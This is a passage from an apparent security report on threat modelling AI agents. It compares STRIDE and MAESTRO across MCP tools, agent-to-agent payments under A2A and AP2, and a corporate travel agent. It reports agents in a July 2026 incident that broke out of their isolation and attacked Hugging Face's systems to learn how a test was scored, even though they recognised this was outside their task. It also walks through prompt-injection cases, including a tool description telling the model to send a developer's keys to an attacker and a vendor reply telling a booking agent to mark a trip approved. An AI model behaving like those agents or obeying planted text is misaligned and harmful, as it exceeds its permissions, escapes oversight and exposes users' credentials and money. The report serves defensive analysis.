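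Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it takes. The assistant gives all of this to its model, which relies on the descriptions to choose a tool. The server's author writes the description and the protocol doesn't check it, so it can contain a prompt injection.

Schneider's example is a server for a package manager, a program that fetches the libraries a project needs. The tool's description contains an instruction for the model to send the developer's keys to an outside address, supposedly to check them, whenever she asks about those libraries. She gets a correct answer and doesn't notice that her keys have been sent.

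A malicious tool can do harm without being run. Shen and colleagues give the example of a weather tool whose description contains an instruction for the model to blind-copy the attacker on every email. When the developer later uses a trustworthy email tool to send a confidential report, the attacker receives it too.

The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires the user's consent before any call. It also advises against trusting descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. Consent offers little protection in the weather example, because the developer wants to send the email and can easily overlook the extra recipient.

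### When an approved tool changes

A trusted server can become dangerous later. In another of Shen and colleagues' examples, a calculator passes a company's review. Six months later, an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and adds instructions for stealing cloud credentials to the tool's description. The developer has already approved the calculator and never sees the new text. Security researchers call this a rug pull, and it can also happen without a break-in, for example if the maintainer decides to collect users' keys, or if the server's web domain expires and an attacker buys it.

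MCP allows tools to change because their authors need to update them. The March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) says that servers with a notification feature "should" announce a changed tool list. The notice is not mandatory, and an attacker running a server has good reason not to send it. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets the assistant keep a copy of the tool list for as long as the server permits. When the copy expires, the assistant fetches the server's current list, which may differ from the approved version.

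The July revision also forbids a server to vary its tool list between connections, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026). A server that follows this rule will show the same tools at any given moment to a reviewer and a developer with the same permissions. But the list can still change over time, and a server may not comply with the rule.

### Thirty-eight threats in six categories

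In a data flow diagram, an MCP server that someone else runs is an external entity with four flows. The assistant requests the tool list, receives it, calls a tool and receives the result. STRIDE-per-element therefore adds 14 checks for each server, two for the server itself and three for each flow. A team can easily forget the flow that carries the tool list, because it only prepares for tool calls. Even if the team includes it, encryption doesn't help, because the danger comes from the server's owner or whoever has taken over the owner's account.

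Shen and colleagues give each of their 38 threats at least one STRIDE category. In a later paper on *MCPThreatHive*, a program that collects and classifies reports of MCP threats, the same three authors (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describe these as the threats' "primary" categories. But the original table gives 15 of the threats two or three categories and marks none as primary. The distribution depends on how one counts:

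| STRIDE category | Threats that list it first | Threats that list it at all |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 8 | 9 |
| Tampering | 15 | 16 |
| Repudiation | 1 | 3 |
| Information disclosure | 8 | 12 |
| Denial of service | 1 | 4 |
| Elevation of privilege | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 38 | 55 |

The right-hand column is the better guide because, in 14 of the 15 threats with several categories, the letters follow the order of the STRIDE acronym. Elevation of privilege therefore rarely comes first, even where it matters most. Tampering ranks first in both columns, partly because an attacker can put instructions in many places, including tool descriptions, input fields and the files a tool returns.

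Some of the assignments are hard to defend. Shen and colleagues put indirect prompt injection under information disclosure but "resource content poisoning" under tampering, although both consist of instructions hidden in files or web pages that a tool returns. Tampering describes what the attacker does to the model's input, while information disclosure describes one possible result. In one of their own examples of prompt injection, the agent instead deletes every backup file, which discloses nothing.

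Shen and colleagues classify the rug pull as tampering and repudiation. Tampering fits if an attacker has hijacked the maintainer's account, but it fits less well if the maintainer rewrites his own tool, since Kohnfelder and Garg had unauthorised changes in mind. Shen and colleagues don't explain why they chose repudiation, but it does lead to a useful control, which is for the company to keep a copy of the approved description. Without that copy, the maintainer can deny having changed the description.

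In the *MCPThreatHive* paper, Shen and colleagues call STRIDE useful as a "classification backbone" but say it does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning, because it describes threats in terms of predictable system behaviour. Consistent with this, they compiled their catalogue by asking what an attacker could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust" in each part of the protocol. "Forge" and "exhaust" are close to STRIDE's spoofing and denial of service, but "control" and "inject" draw attention to the text the model reads, which STRIDE's category names do not.

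There is little evidence that classification works. *MCPThreatHive* uses a language model to assign the categories and reports a test on one known incident from 2025, in which instructions in a public GitHub repository led an assistant to leak data from a private one. The program's threat labels matched those of experts, who had called the incident indirect prompt injection combined with data theft. The experts did not use STRIDE categories, so the test does not show whether "information disclosure" was the right category.

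A detailed catalogue also goes out of date faster than STRIDE's six broad categories. Shen and colleagues published theirs in March 2026, and one entry covers attackers who steal an MCP session identifier. The protocol's July revision removed those sessions. Servers that need to keep information from earlier calls now issue their own identifiers, which an attacker might steal instead, so the entry has to be rewritten but the spoofing check is still needed.

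### Schneider's attack tree and its layers

Schneider starts from the attacker's goal, which is to steal the developer's credentials and use them to release code with a hidden way in. He breaks it down into an attack tree, a diagram in which each node is a condition for the goal, and tags each node with a MAESTRO layer:

1. **The developer installs a malicious server that looks harmless (L7).** The tag directs attention to the marketplaces and registries where developers find servers. Possible controls are a list of approved servers and a check of who publishes each one.
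2. **Malicious instructions reach the agent**, in either of two ways:
   - **The tool's description contains them from the start (L3).** The tag points to the framework that passes descriptions to the model. The assistant can reject unexpected fields, or a person can read the full text before approving it.
   - **A legitimate tool changes after approval (L7).** The assistant can compare each description with the approved one and ask for a new approval if they differ.
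3. **The server has access to stored credentials (L4).** This is a matter of deployment. A package manager's server has no need for the keys to the cloud accounts, so administrators can run it in isolation without them.
4. **The agent can connect to the attacker's address (L4).** Administrators can limit outgoing connections to a list of known addresses.

AND links join the four numbered conditions, so the attacker needs all of them and the defenders can stop the attack by removing any one. An OR link joins the two alternatives under condition 2, so blocking only one leaves the other open. MAESTRO's layers and STRIDE's categories don't contain this information. The tags show two nodes in L7, two in L4 and one in L3, but they don't show that a strict limit on outgoing connections would stop the whole attack while a perfect check of descriptions at installation would not.

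The links also expose a mistake in the tree, which Schneider describes as simplified. It requires a malicious server at installation in every case, but a rug pull starts with a legitimate one. As drawn, the tree has the form

malicious server AND (hidden instructions OR later change) AND credentials AND connection

It should be

[(malicious server AND hidden instructions) OR (legitimate server AND later change)] AND credentials AND connection

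The difference changes the value of one control.

| Control, if it works perfectly | Effect in Schneider's tree | Effect in the corrected tree |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting servers before installation | Stops the attack | Leaves the later change |
| Reading descriptions at installation | Leaves the later change | Leaves the later change |
| Keeping credentials out of reach | Stops the attack | Stops the attack |
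| Limiting outgoing connections | Stops the attack | Stops the attack |

A company that relied on the tree as drawn could put all its effort into vetting and still fall victim to a rug pull.

The corrected tree still omits a simpler attack. A server that runs on the developer's computer often has all her access rights, so it could read the keys and send them off without giving the model any instructions. This is ordinary malware, which a STRIDE team would find under tampering or elevation of privilege. To stop it, the limits on credentials and connections have to apply to the server as well as the agent.

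MAESTRO helps find what the tree leaves out. None of the tree's five tags is L5, the layer for logs and monitoring, although the theft of the keys leaves no trace in the assistant's answer. A team that goes through the layers afterwards, as Schneider recommends, would reach L5 and ask whether anyone records which tools the agent called and with what inputs. Such a record would not prevent the theft, but it would help the company find out which keys to replace.

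STRIDE's categories can't replace the tree either. Shen and colleagues list the chaining of harmless tools as a single threat, under tampering and denial of service, but all three of their scenarios end with stolen data and none makes a service unavailable. The categories also don't show which tools have to be present together, so a defender can't use them to decide which tools to separate.

### Threat modelling during the build

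TITO, the code scanner that Leath and Huang presented in February 2026, makes threat modelling part of the build process. It reads the source code and lists the system's assets, such as databases and passwords, and the data flows between them. It also looks for signs of an agent, including calls to a language model, lists of tools and stored memory. It gives each threat a MAESTRO layer and a category from STRIDE-LM, which adds lateral movement and malware to STRIDE. The program assigns these categories using keywords and public lists of weaknesses and attack techniques, according to Leathal1's GitHub page for the project, *TITO*.

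TITO can run whenever a developer proposes a code change. It compares the threats before and after the change, posts the new ones beside the proposal and can block the change if any are critical. A developer who gives an agent another tool therefore learns about the new threats while the tool is still easy to remove, and the team doesn't have to redraw a diagram.

Leath and Huang's post gives figures for the sample agent described earlier, and the project page on Leath's GitHub account, Leathal1, gives figures for a payments platform.

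| | Sample AI agent | JoonaPay, a payments platform |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 24 | 655 |
| Data flows | 169 | 5,205 |
| Threats | 9 | 19 |
| Duration | About 3 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Main findings | An exposed key; a route from a user's message to commands on the host | Passwords in the code; payment functions that require no login; a four-step route to the payment database |

Applying STRIDE-per-element to JoonaPay by hand would be impractical. The 5,205 data flows alone would require 15,615 checks (three per flow), or about 1,300 hours at five minutes per check.

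But the figures are weak evidence that the 19 threats are the right ones. They all come from the tool's developers, who don't report false alarms or missed threats. Leath also sells a paid version, and Huang created MAESTRO. Their Cloud Security Alliance post puts the sample agent under a heading about a real AI agent, but the text calls it "representative". The JoonaPay findings are ordinary software flaws, so they don't show what the MAESTRO layers add.

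One finding may be a false alarm. TITO flagged as critical that the sample agent sends its OpenAI key to an outside address. The post doesn't identify the address, but if it belongs to OpenAI, the agent is just logging in to the service as usual.

Leath and Huang add that they have scanned dozens of other, unnamed agents, and that every agent with access to tools had critical findings. If so, the rating doesn't help a team tell a dangerous agent from a reasonably safe one, and a rule against all critical threats would block every such project at the first scan. Reporting only new threats avoids this, but the team then has to deal with the existing ones separately. TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent.

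As with the travel agent, layer numbers are a poor basis for comparing reports. Leathal1 puts attacks through MCP servers in a tools and integration layer, which the project page numbers L4. Huang's L4 is deployment and infrastructure, and Schneider tags a malicious server L7.

A scan during the build has a more serious gap in this case, because it doesn't start when the owner of an outside server rewrites a tool's description without anyone proposing a change to the company's own code. Leath and Huang acknowledge that TITO mainly covers L1 to L3 and that the remaining layers require information from running systems. They plan to add alerts for changes to an agent's list of tools.

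A team can close part of this gap now by saving the approved tool descriptions in its code repository. The build system can compare them with the server's current list every day and stop the assistant from using any tool whose description has changed. To accept the new description, someone then has to change a file in the repository, which triggers the usual review.

Specialised scanners also cover only some of the threats. Shen and colleagues checked five MCP security tools against their list of 38 threats and concluded that together the tools cover at most 18, but their table lists only ten different threats as covered. One of the tools, MCP-Scan, covers rug pulls, and none covers indirect prompt injection.

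STRIDE can also be automated, so automation is not an advantage specific to MAESTRO. *STRIDE GPT* uses language models to produce STRIDE threat models and attack trees from a description of an application, and can also analyse code.

### Questions about the supplier

For the coding assistant, the team has to examine the people behind each tool as well as the tool itself. MAESTRO gives it a better start than STRIDE, because Huang lists compromised components under L3 and supply chain attacks among the threats that cross layers. But those entries don't tell the team what to find out about a particular server. Four questions follow from the attacks above:

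- Who can change the tool or its description, and how well does that person protect the account?
- How will the company notice a change?
- Which credentials, files and addresses could the tool reach on the day it turned malicious?
- Can the company quickly go back to an earlier version or switch the tool off?

The usual way to notice changes to a tool definition is with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. The assistant stores the hash of each approved definition and checks it before every call. Schneider points out that this catches only half of the rug pulls he has in mind, because a server can change what a tool does without changing its description, and the hash will stay the same. The company then depends on the limits it has already placed on the tool's credentials and connections, and on monitoring that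 would detect, for example, a read-only tool contacting an unfamiliar address.

A company can't count on an auditor to ask for these controls. Schneider compared his attack tree with AIUC-1, a standard under which outside auditors certify AI agents. The standard requires companies to vet model providers, but not developers of MCP servers, and its July 2026 version makes checking tool definitions for later changes optional. He therefore advises teams to record next to each such control which node of the tree it blocks, because a colleague trimming the list to match the standard may otherwise remove it.

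The approval should have an end date. A changed hash is a clear reason to review a tool again, but a project can be sold, get a new maintainer or change the code on its server without changing the description. If approval expires after a few months, somebody has to answer the four questions again even when nothing seems to have changed.

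## Agents that pay and delegate across company lines

A company that uses an outside tool can decide what the tool can access and when to switch it off. It has less control when its agent buys from another company's agent, because the seller chooses its agent's model, instructions and tools and doesn't have to disclose them. Google introduced two open protocols that cover such purchases. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets the agents find each other and exchange work, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds proof that the buyer agreed to pay.

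### From Agent Card to signed mandate

A2A dates from April 2025 and complements MCP, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), an analysis of the A2A specification. MCP connects an agent to its tools, and A2A connects it to other agents. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one agent delegates a task to another. The first agent downloads the second agent's Agent Card, a public file that lists the second agent's skills, address and login method. The first agent then logs in and sends the task. The second agent reports progress, asks for more information if necessary and returns the result.

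An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a buyer who wants a pair of shoes as soon as the price drops below $100. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- the shopping agent finds the shoes and makes the purchase;
- the merchant puts together the checkout (the items and the price) and signs it;
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment;
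- the merchant payment processor collects the money;
- the trusted surface, a screen that works without a language model, shows the buyer what she is approving and obtains her consent.

The buyer gives her approval through mandates, which are signed records of what the agent may do. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the credential provider and the processor what it may pay. If the buyer is present, she approves closed mandates for a specific checkout. If she will be away, she approves open mandates, which contain limits such as a maximum price and a list of shops. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself, and the merchant and the credential provider check them against her limits. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can use her approval to pay for a different purchase.

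AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and it requires developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent may choose a bad product, but it can't exceed the limits the buyer signed. This protection depends on the limits being right when the buyer signs them.

### Five ways to set up the same purchase

*Beyond the Mandate*, published in August 2026 by Avital Aviv and three colleagues, examines where that protection fails. AP2 lets companies decide how to arrange their agents and tools, so the paper distinguishes five architectures. The first in the table is the baseline, and each later one exposes at least one threat that none of the earlier ones do.

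| Architecture | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Single agents | One shopping agent and one merchant agent, which communicate over A2A |
| Separate tools | The same, with an MCP server on each side and nothing shared between them |
| Teams of agents | Several specialised agents on each side, for example one for prices and one for checkout |
| Marketplace | One visible merchant identity, with other sellers behind it |
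| Shared tools | One MCP server that both sides use |

The architecture determines how much an attacker gains. Someone who takes over a tool server in the second architecture influences one side of the purchase, while the same break-in in the last architecture affects both the buyer's cart and the seller's prices.

Aviv and colleagues also divide each purchase into five phases: preparing identities and keys, assembling the cart, authorising the mandates, verifying and using them, and keeping the records for disputes. The phases don't always happen in that order, because an absent buyer signs her open mandates before the cart exists. The attacks occur at eleven surfaces. Seven are roles and the systems behind them, including the registry where agents find one another. Two are the A2A and MCP channels, and the last two are data: the signed records, and outside information such as product catalogues.

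### Forty-eight threats and five attacks

Aviv and colleagues define each threat by its actor, the surface attacked, the actor's capability (access or knowledge) and the actor's goal. They tag each threat with its MAESTRO layer and record the architecture for scoring. Using four kinds of actor, eighteen capabilities and six goals, they identify 48 threats. Ten corrupt the context from which an agent forms a mandate, nine the signing authority, thirteen the software and sources of trust, nine the transaction state, and seven the records that show who was responsible.

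No complete public AP2 system existed, so the researchers built their own and carried out five attacks on it, covering the eight threats they had rated highest.

| Attack | Actor | Surface | Capability | Goal | Layer tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated spending limit | Merchant | Shopping agent, catalogue and tool channel | Writes catalogue text and controls a tool's results | A valid signature on terms the buyer didn't intend | L1, L1, L3 |
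| Look-alike tool | Rival merchant | Shared tool channel | Runs a tool server | Unauthorised payment | L3, L3 |
| Theft of a rival's payment tokens | Merchant on the same platform | Credential provider | Ordinary access to its interface | Breach of confidentiality | L6 |
| Downgrade to AP2's first version | Outsider on the route by which agents find each other | A2A channel | Alters messages | Unauthorised payment or a changed mandate | L7 |
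| False fraud score | Fraudster with a stolen card | Own shopping agent | Controls the agent's computer | Unauthorised payment | L6 |

In the first attack, a buyer asks for one camera at no more than $50 and then leaves. Her shopping agent is a team of agents, one of which compares each proposed mandate with her request. A recent change to that agent's instructions lets it accept deviations that the context seems to justify. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need headroom up to $80. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee, so the shopping agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit that allows payment to anyone. The trusted surface presents the higher limit and the open payee as normal headroom, and the buyer approves them. The merchant then charges $80, which is within the signed limit, and every signature is valid.

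### How far the scores and the STRIDE comparison can be trusted

The scores come from the formula

score = 0.97 × (*C* + *A*) / 2

where *C* is the threat's severity on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, and *A* measures how much the agent's nature makes it worse. *A* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, memory and tool use, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The factor 0.97 reflects that the attacks are demonstrations and not yet known from real use. For the manipulated catalogue text, *C* is 8.3 and *A* is 6.5, which gives 7.2 and puts the threat just inside the High band, which starts at 7.0. Reusing an old mandate scores 6.3 with single agents but 6.7 with teams, whose members can all use it at once.

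Averaging the two values makes conventional flaws rank lower. Even a flaw with the maximum *C* of 10 needs an *A* of at least 4.5 to count as High. The theft of a signing key, which lets the thief produce valid mandates, is not among the eight High threats, so a company that dealt only with those eight would not address it.

Eight independent raters applied the same scoring rules to a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original score. Agreement was good, although the bands are wide (Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9). The raters received the threats ready-made, so the study doesn't show whether other people would find the same threats or assign them to the same layers.

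Aviv and colleagues also checked how much of their catalogue a STRIDE analysis would produce. They ran STRIDE GPT once for each architecture and obtained 124 threat scenarios. These covered 19 of the catalogue's 48 threats fully and 13 partly, and added no new ones. STRIDE GPT did best on signing authority, covering eight of nine threats, and worst on the records, covering three of seven.

STRIDE itself can probably cover more than two thirds of the threats. A language model judged which scenarios matched a threat, and the researchers reviewed only the matches it reported, so they could have missed matches the model overlooked. The study also compared five automated runs with the work of four researchers who had studied the protocol closely. A human STRIDE team with the same knowledge might have found more.

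### A written rule for the layers

The booking agent's threats ended up in different layers depending on who assigned them. *Beyond the Mandate* has explicit rules to prevent this. A threat belongs to L1 only if it depends on how the model behaves. If the attacker changes a tool's metadata, such as its description, the threat goes to L7, L3 or L2, depending on the object affected. Misleading catalogue text is L1 because the attack exploits the model's response to it, and a poisoned MCP tool description is L7. Schneider classified hidden instructions in a tool description as L3.

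With a shared rule, a difference between two teams' totals is more likely to mean that they found different threats. A reader can also check each tag against the rule and correct it. But these rules leave gaps. A poisoned description also works through the model's behaviour, and only the example shows that the metadata rule takes precedence. The rules also don't specify which objects belong to L7, L3 and L2. The analysis has a clearer tie-break for grouping threats into families. If an attack corrupts several things, its family depends on the first one to break AP2's guarantees. A team could use the same tie-break for layers.

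Two MAESTRO threat models of A2A from 2025 show how much the assignment of threats to layers varies without a rule, even though Ken Huang and Idan Habler worked on both. Habler and colleagues list ten threats and tag eight of them with more than one layer, for twenty tags in total. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) lists fourteen threats and assigns each to a single layer.

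| Threat | Habler and colleagues | Huang and Habler |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor A2A server | L4 | L3 |
| Hidden or altered logs | L3, L6 | L5 |
| Stolen credentials | L3, L4, L6, L7 | L6 |
| Malicious text sent to an agent | L1, L2 (in an Agent Card) | L1, L2, L3 (in messages) |

In the last row, Huang and Habler have three separate entries in which an attacker puts malicious content into a message, so a count of their threats will include this attack three times.

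The entries also differ in how specific they are. Habler and colleagues describe replay precisely. An attacker captures a valid task request and sends it again, and a one-time number in each request prevents this. But their single entry on authentication covers forged tokens, stolen tokens, weak checks and insecure storage. Huang and Habler's only L7 threat is a malicious agent, and they give its attack route as "Attacker compromises one agent and uses it to attack others", which adds little to the name. A developer couldn't tell from this what to test. Later work is more specific. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) distinguishes ten ways to manipulate an Agent Card, a subject Habler and colleagues cover in two of their ten entries.

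### STRIDE on one exchange

A STRIDE team at the buyer's company can draw the exchange as one process (its shopping agent), one outside party (the merchant's agent) and two data flows (a request and a reply). This gives six checks for the process, two for the outside party and three for each data flow, or 14 in total. The merchant's team draws the same exchange with the roles reversed and has 14 checks of its own. The table gives one example for each category.

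| Category | What could go wrong | What prevents or settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another server poses as the merchant | A signature from a key known to be the merchant's |
| Tampering | Someone changes the amount in a signed mandate or attaches it to another checkout | The signature or hash no longer matches |
| Repudiation | The buyer denies the purchase | The signed mandates and receipts |
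| Information disclosure | The merchant learns which other shops the buyer would accept | The agent reveals only the limits this merchant has to check |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the merchant with invalid mandates | A limit on requests |
| Elevation of privilege | An agent with approval for one purchase makes two | The credential provider refuses the second payment, which AP2 allows but doesn't require |

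STRIDE's categories are exact for identities, signatures and records because each check has a definite answer, such as whether a key belongs to the merchant. They also fit two of the five demonstrated attacks. The downgrade is spoofing because the attacker's address differs from the official one only by a digit 1 in place of the letter l. An exact comparison stops it. The look-alike attack depends on a false identity at both steps. A rival's tool first poses as the platform's pricing tool and collects transaction numbers. The rival then uses one of these to request payment credentials, and the credential provider doesn't check the caller's role.

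*Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* (Huang and Huang, 2025) applies STRIDE and MAESTRO to AP2's first version and concludes that MAESTRO reveals risks STRIDE misses. But it lists six threats under STRIDE, one per category, and 22 entries under MAESTRO. Some of the 22, such as impostor merchants and falsified logs, are ordinary spoofing and tampering, while others, such as agents that jointly inflate prices, have no clear STRIDE category.

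### A corrupted goal that agents pass on faithfully

Five of the six attacker goals in *Beyond the Mandate* have a close counterpart in STRIDE, including one called repudiation. The exception is obtaining a valid signature on terms the buyer didn't intend, as in the camera purchase. The merchant is who he claims to be and is allowed to edit his own catalogue. Nobody changes the mandate after the buyer signs it. The record is complete, and it counts against her because it proves that she accepted an $80 limit. Elevation of privilege is the closest category, since the merchant obtains more authority than she meant to give, but she granted it herself. An analyst who knows the attack can classify it as tampering with the model's input, as with EchoLeak.

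The problem is harder when a third company is involved. Suppose the shopping agent, now working with the $80 limit, asks another company's agent to find the camera. The second agent receives an unaltered request from the right sender, which has permission to make it. It logs everything and passes the request to merchants unchanged. All fourteen of its team's checks can pass, because the error arose at a company that appears in the diagram only as an outside party. Under STRIDE-per-element, the team checks whether an outside party could be an impostor or deny its actions, but not whether a genuine one is pursuing the wrong goal.

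MAESTRO does name this threat, which Huang lists among the cross-layer threats as goal misalignment cascades. Aviv and colleagues include a similar one, a chain of agents whose individual actions are valid but together exceed what the user wanted. It can still be hard to detect. They built a scanner that combines code checks, comparisons between roles and simulated attacks, and tried it on 18 cases in their own test system. It found all nine cases in which the attacker exploited weaknesses in keys, software, transaction state or similar, but missed four of the nine that involved manipulated context or intent, including the chain of agents.

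Stronger signatures don't solve the problem either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) used prompt injection to attack a prototype built with AP2's first version. According to Aviv and colleagues' summary, the attacks changed product rankings and leaked user data despite the signed mandates. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a defence that ties each mandate to the circumstances of its use. The defence takes only about 3.8 milliseconds, but its developers say it doesn't stop text that misleads the agent.

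For the camera purchase, Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and reject any limit above the buyer's own. To make that comparison, it needs a reliable copy of her limit. A figure reported by the shopping agent may already be wrong, so she could type $50 into the trusted surface herself.

Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so chains of agents need further controls. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from experiments that each agent should be able to verify where an authorisation came from, and that the authority should shrink at each step. A second agent could then reject a request for $80 if the buyer had signed for $50. If she had signed for $80 by mistake, the check would succeed, so her company has to catch the error before she signs.

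## The travel agent across the whole company, modelled with both methods

An agent that works for a single company can need both methods, just as agents that pay one another can. In the third version of Bishop Fox's travel assistant, the booking agent deals with managers who approve trips, staff who maintain the records, and vendors whose software may try to influence it. Bishop Fox recommends a blended approach for this version, using STRIDE to survey everything around the agent and MAESTRO to examine the agent itself in detail.

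Bishop Fox's example consists of a diagram, three kinds of actor and a few threats, without a procedure. The steps below fill that gap with parts of the Agentic Threat Modeling playbook and of Schneider's method:

1. Draw the whole system, with its actors and trust boundaries.
2. Run STRIDE on the drawing.
3. Run MAESTRO on the agent and everything it depends on.
4. Trace attack paths from one finding to the next.
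5. Merge duplicates.
6. Score the threats.
7. Give each threat a control and an owner.
8. Check that no layer or boundary was skipped.

### Three actors around the agent

Bishop Fox's first actor is an honest employee who makes a mistake. Her login may have expired, she may mistype a name, or the company's records about her may be wrong. She may also write a date that the agent reads differently. If she works in London and types 03/04, she means 3 April, but an agent that expects American dates will book 4 March. The agent followed its input correctly, but she gets the wrong flight and trusts the agent less.

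Such mistakes are easy to miss in testing. The dates in the original example request, 20 and 24 January, can be read only one way because no month has a number above 12. A date is ambiguous only when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 dates a year (12 × 12 − 12), or 36%.

The second actor is an attacker inside or outside the company. He may manipulate the agent's input, exploit its connections to other systems, or use it to get into those systems. An outsider has to get the agent to read his text, for example through a vendor's reply. An insider may have an easier way, such as permission to edit the list of preferred vendors.

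Bishop Fox calls the third actor an adversarial AI. Its example is a flight vendor that structures its replies to influence the agent, moving part of the price from the ticket into fees. Suppose one vendor offers a ticket for $180 plus $90 in fees, and another charges $220 with everything included. An agent that compares only ticket prices will choose the first offer and pay $270. If the agent also checks only the ticket price against the company's limit of $250 per flight, it won't detect that the total exceeds the limit. A filter against prompt injection won't help, because the replies contain no hidden instructions and every figure is true. The vendor doesn't need an AI for this, since a person could set the same prices.

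Agentic Threat Modeling has its own list of five actors: external attackers, malicious insiders, compromised agents, state-sponsored groups and automated threats. All are adversaries, so the honest employee is missing. A team that uses this list should add her, since neither STRIDE's categories nor MAESTRO's layers would lead the team to the date problem.

### Why some teams treat their own agent as an insider

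Bishop Fox's three actors don't include a compromised agent. But Bishop Fox says that some organisations, which it doesn't name, begin their threat modelling by assuming that their own agents are insider threats. An insider threat is someone who misuses access the company has given them. The travel agent has a login, reads personal data and can start a purchase, and nobody watches each step it takes. MAESTRO's *Templates*, which contains the playbook's forms, advises always including a compromised agent among the actors, because whoever manipulates an agent can use all its permissions.

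Schneider distinguishes an agent that goes rogue from one that somebody hijacks, and he thinks teams tend to forget the hijacked agent. In his example, a customer hides instructions in a support request. The agent that sorts requests passes the instructions to an agent that looks up information, which passes them to an agent that can change accounts. The last agent makes an unauthorised change because it trusts the other two, and a supervising agent then records the change as legitimate. Checking that each agent does its normal job wouldn't reveal the attack.

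To prevent this oversight, Schneider describes each agent as an unwanted user of the system, a technique from Jane Cleland-Huang's 2014 work. He notes what the agent can reach, what rights it has and which trust boundaries it sits on. He then writes a harmful goal for it in the form product teams use for ordinary features. For the travel agent, this could be "As a hijacked booking agent, I want to mark trips as approved, so that a vendor can sell more tickets."

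An agent can also cause harm without being manipulated by an outsider, as an incident in July 2026 showed. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, and agents took part despite recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that, without proper safeguards, agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The models were running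 with reduced safeguards on tasks that called for hacking, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a travel agent would misbehave. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable. The incident is still a good reason for the threat model to cover a travel agent that misbehaves on its own as well as one that an attacker has hijacked.

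Fear of losing a job may deter a human insider from fraud, but it can't deter an agent. The playbook lists deterrents such as visible logs and legal consequences, but these can only influence the people who might manipulate an agent. It also warns that a compromised agent's actions can look like normal variation in a model's output. The company should therefore rely mainly on limiting what the agent can do.

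### The drawing and the two passes

Suppose the company has moved its vendor keys to the separate booking service proposed earlier, which buys a ticket only if the approval database shows an approval. The agent still searches for flights and submits trips for approval. The agent's account can read and write to the approval database, as in Bishop Fox's example.

The drawing then has these elements:

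- **Five outside parties:** the employee, her manager, the travel office that maintains the records, the vendors' services and the model supplier.
- **Four processes:** the agent, the booking service, the approval workflow and the program with which the travel office edits records.
- **Six data stores:** approvals, policies, profiles, preferred vendors, the agent's memory and a log.
- **Thirty-eight flows:** 18 between the agent and nine other elements, 4 between the booking service and the vendors and approvals, 4 between the approval workflow and the manager and approvals, 8 for the editing program, and 4 into the log.

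STRIDE-per-element gives 10 + 24 + 18 + 1 + 114 = 167 checks, compared with 66 for the booking agent alone. At five minutes each, the 167 checks would take almost 14 hours.

A team in a hurry will start with the flows that cross a trust boundary. If the boundary separates the company's systems from the five outside parties, 12 flows cross it. If the team treats the agent as a possible insider, it also draws a boundary around the agent and its memory, which adds 11 flows, for a total of 23. In one of those 11, the agent writes to the approval database. With only the first boundary, the team would have treated that flow as internal traffic and might never have reached it.

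The STRIDE pass produces several findings outside the agent. One member of the travel office can change the list of preferred vendors without a colleague's agreement (tampering). The log records that the agent requested a trip but not which employee asked for it (repudiation). Agentic Threat Modeling tells reviewers to look for this fault in code where a program replaces the user's identity with its own account. The agent can also read and rewrite all the travel policies (information disclosure and tampering). Bishop Fox warns that a vendor's AI could get the agent to change or reveal a policy. A vendor that learns of the $250 limit could charge $249 for a flight it would otherwise sell for less.

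The MAESTRO pass covers a smaller area in more depth. The company has no AI security agents, so it can skip the seven entries in L6 and go through the other 43 of Huang's fifty, which takes just over three and a half hours at the same pace. The L3 entry on input validation leads the team to the free text in vendors' replies, and an L7 entry on price manipulation leads it to the fees. The playbook assigns to L5 the screens where people review an agent's work, so the team asks what the manager sees before she approves a trip. She sees only the agent's own description of it.

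Together, the two passes take about 17 and a half hours. That doesn't include drawing the system, tracing paths or agreeing on controls.

### From a vendor's reply to an unauthorised purchase

So far the team has a list of separate faults. To find out whether they combine, it starts with something an outsider controls and follows its influence until money leaves the company:

1. The agent asks a vendor for fares. The reply includes a sentence in the field for fare conditions, which claims that the company has approved this trip in advance and tells the agent to record the approval.
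2. The agent passes the whole reply to the model, which follows the instruction.
3. The agent changes the trip's status to "approved" in the database.
4. The booking service finds the approval and buys the ticket.

The booking service and the database work correctly, and no one has stolen a password. The earlier advice to check the approval record before each purchase was sound, but it assumed that only a manager could create an approval.

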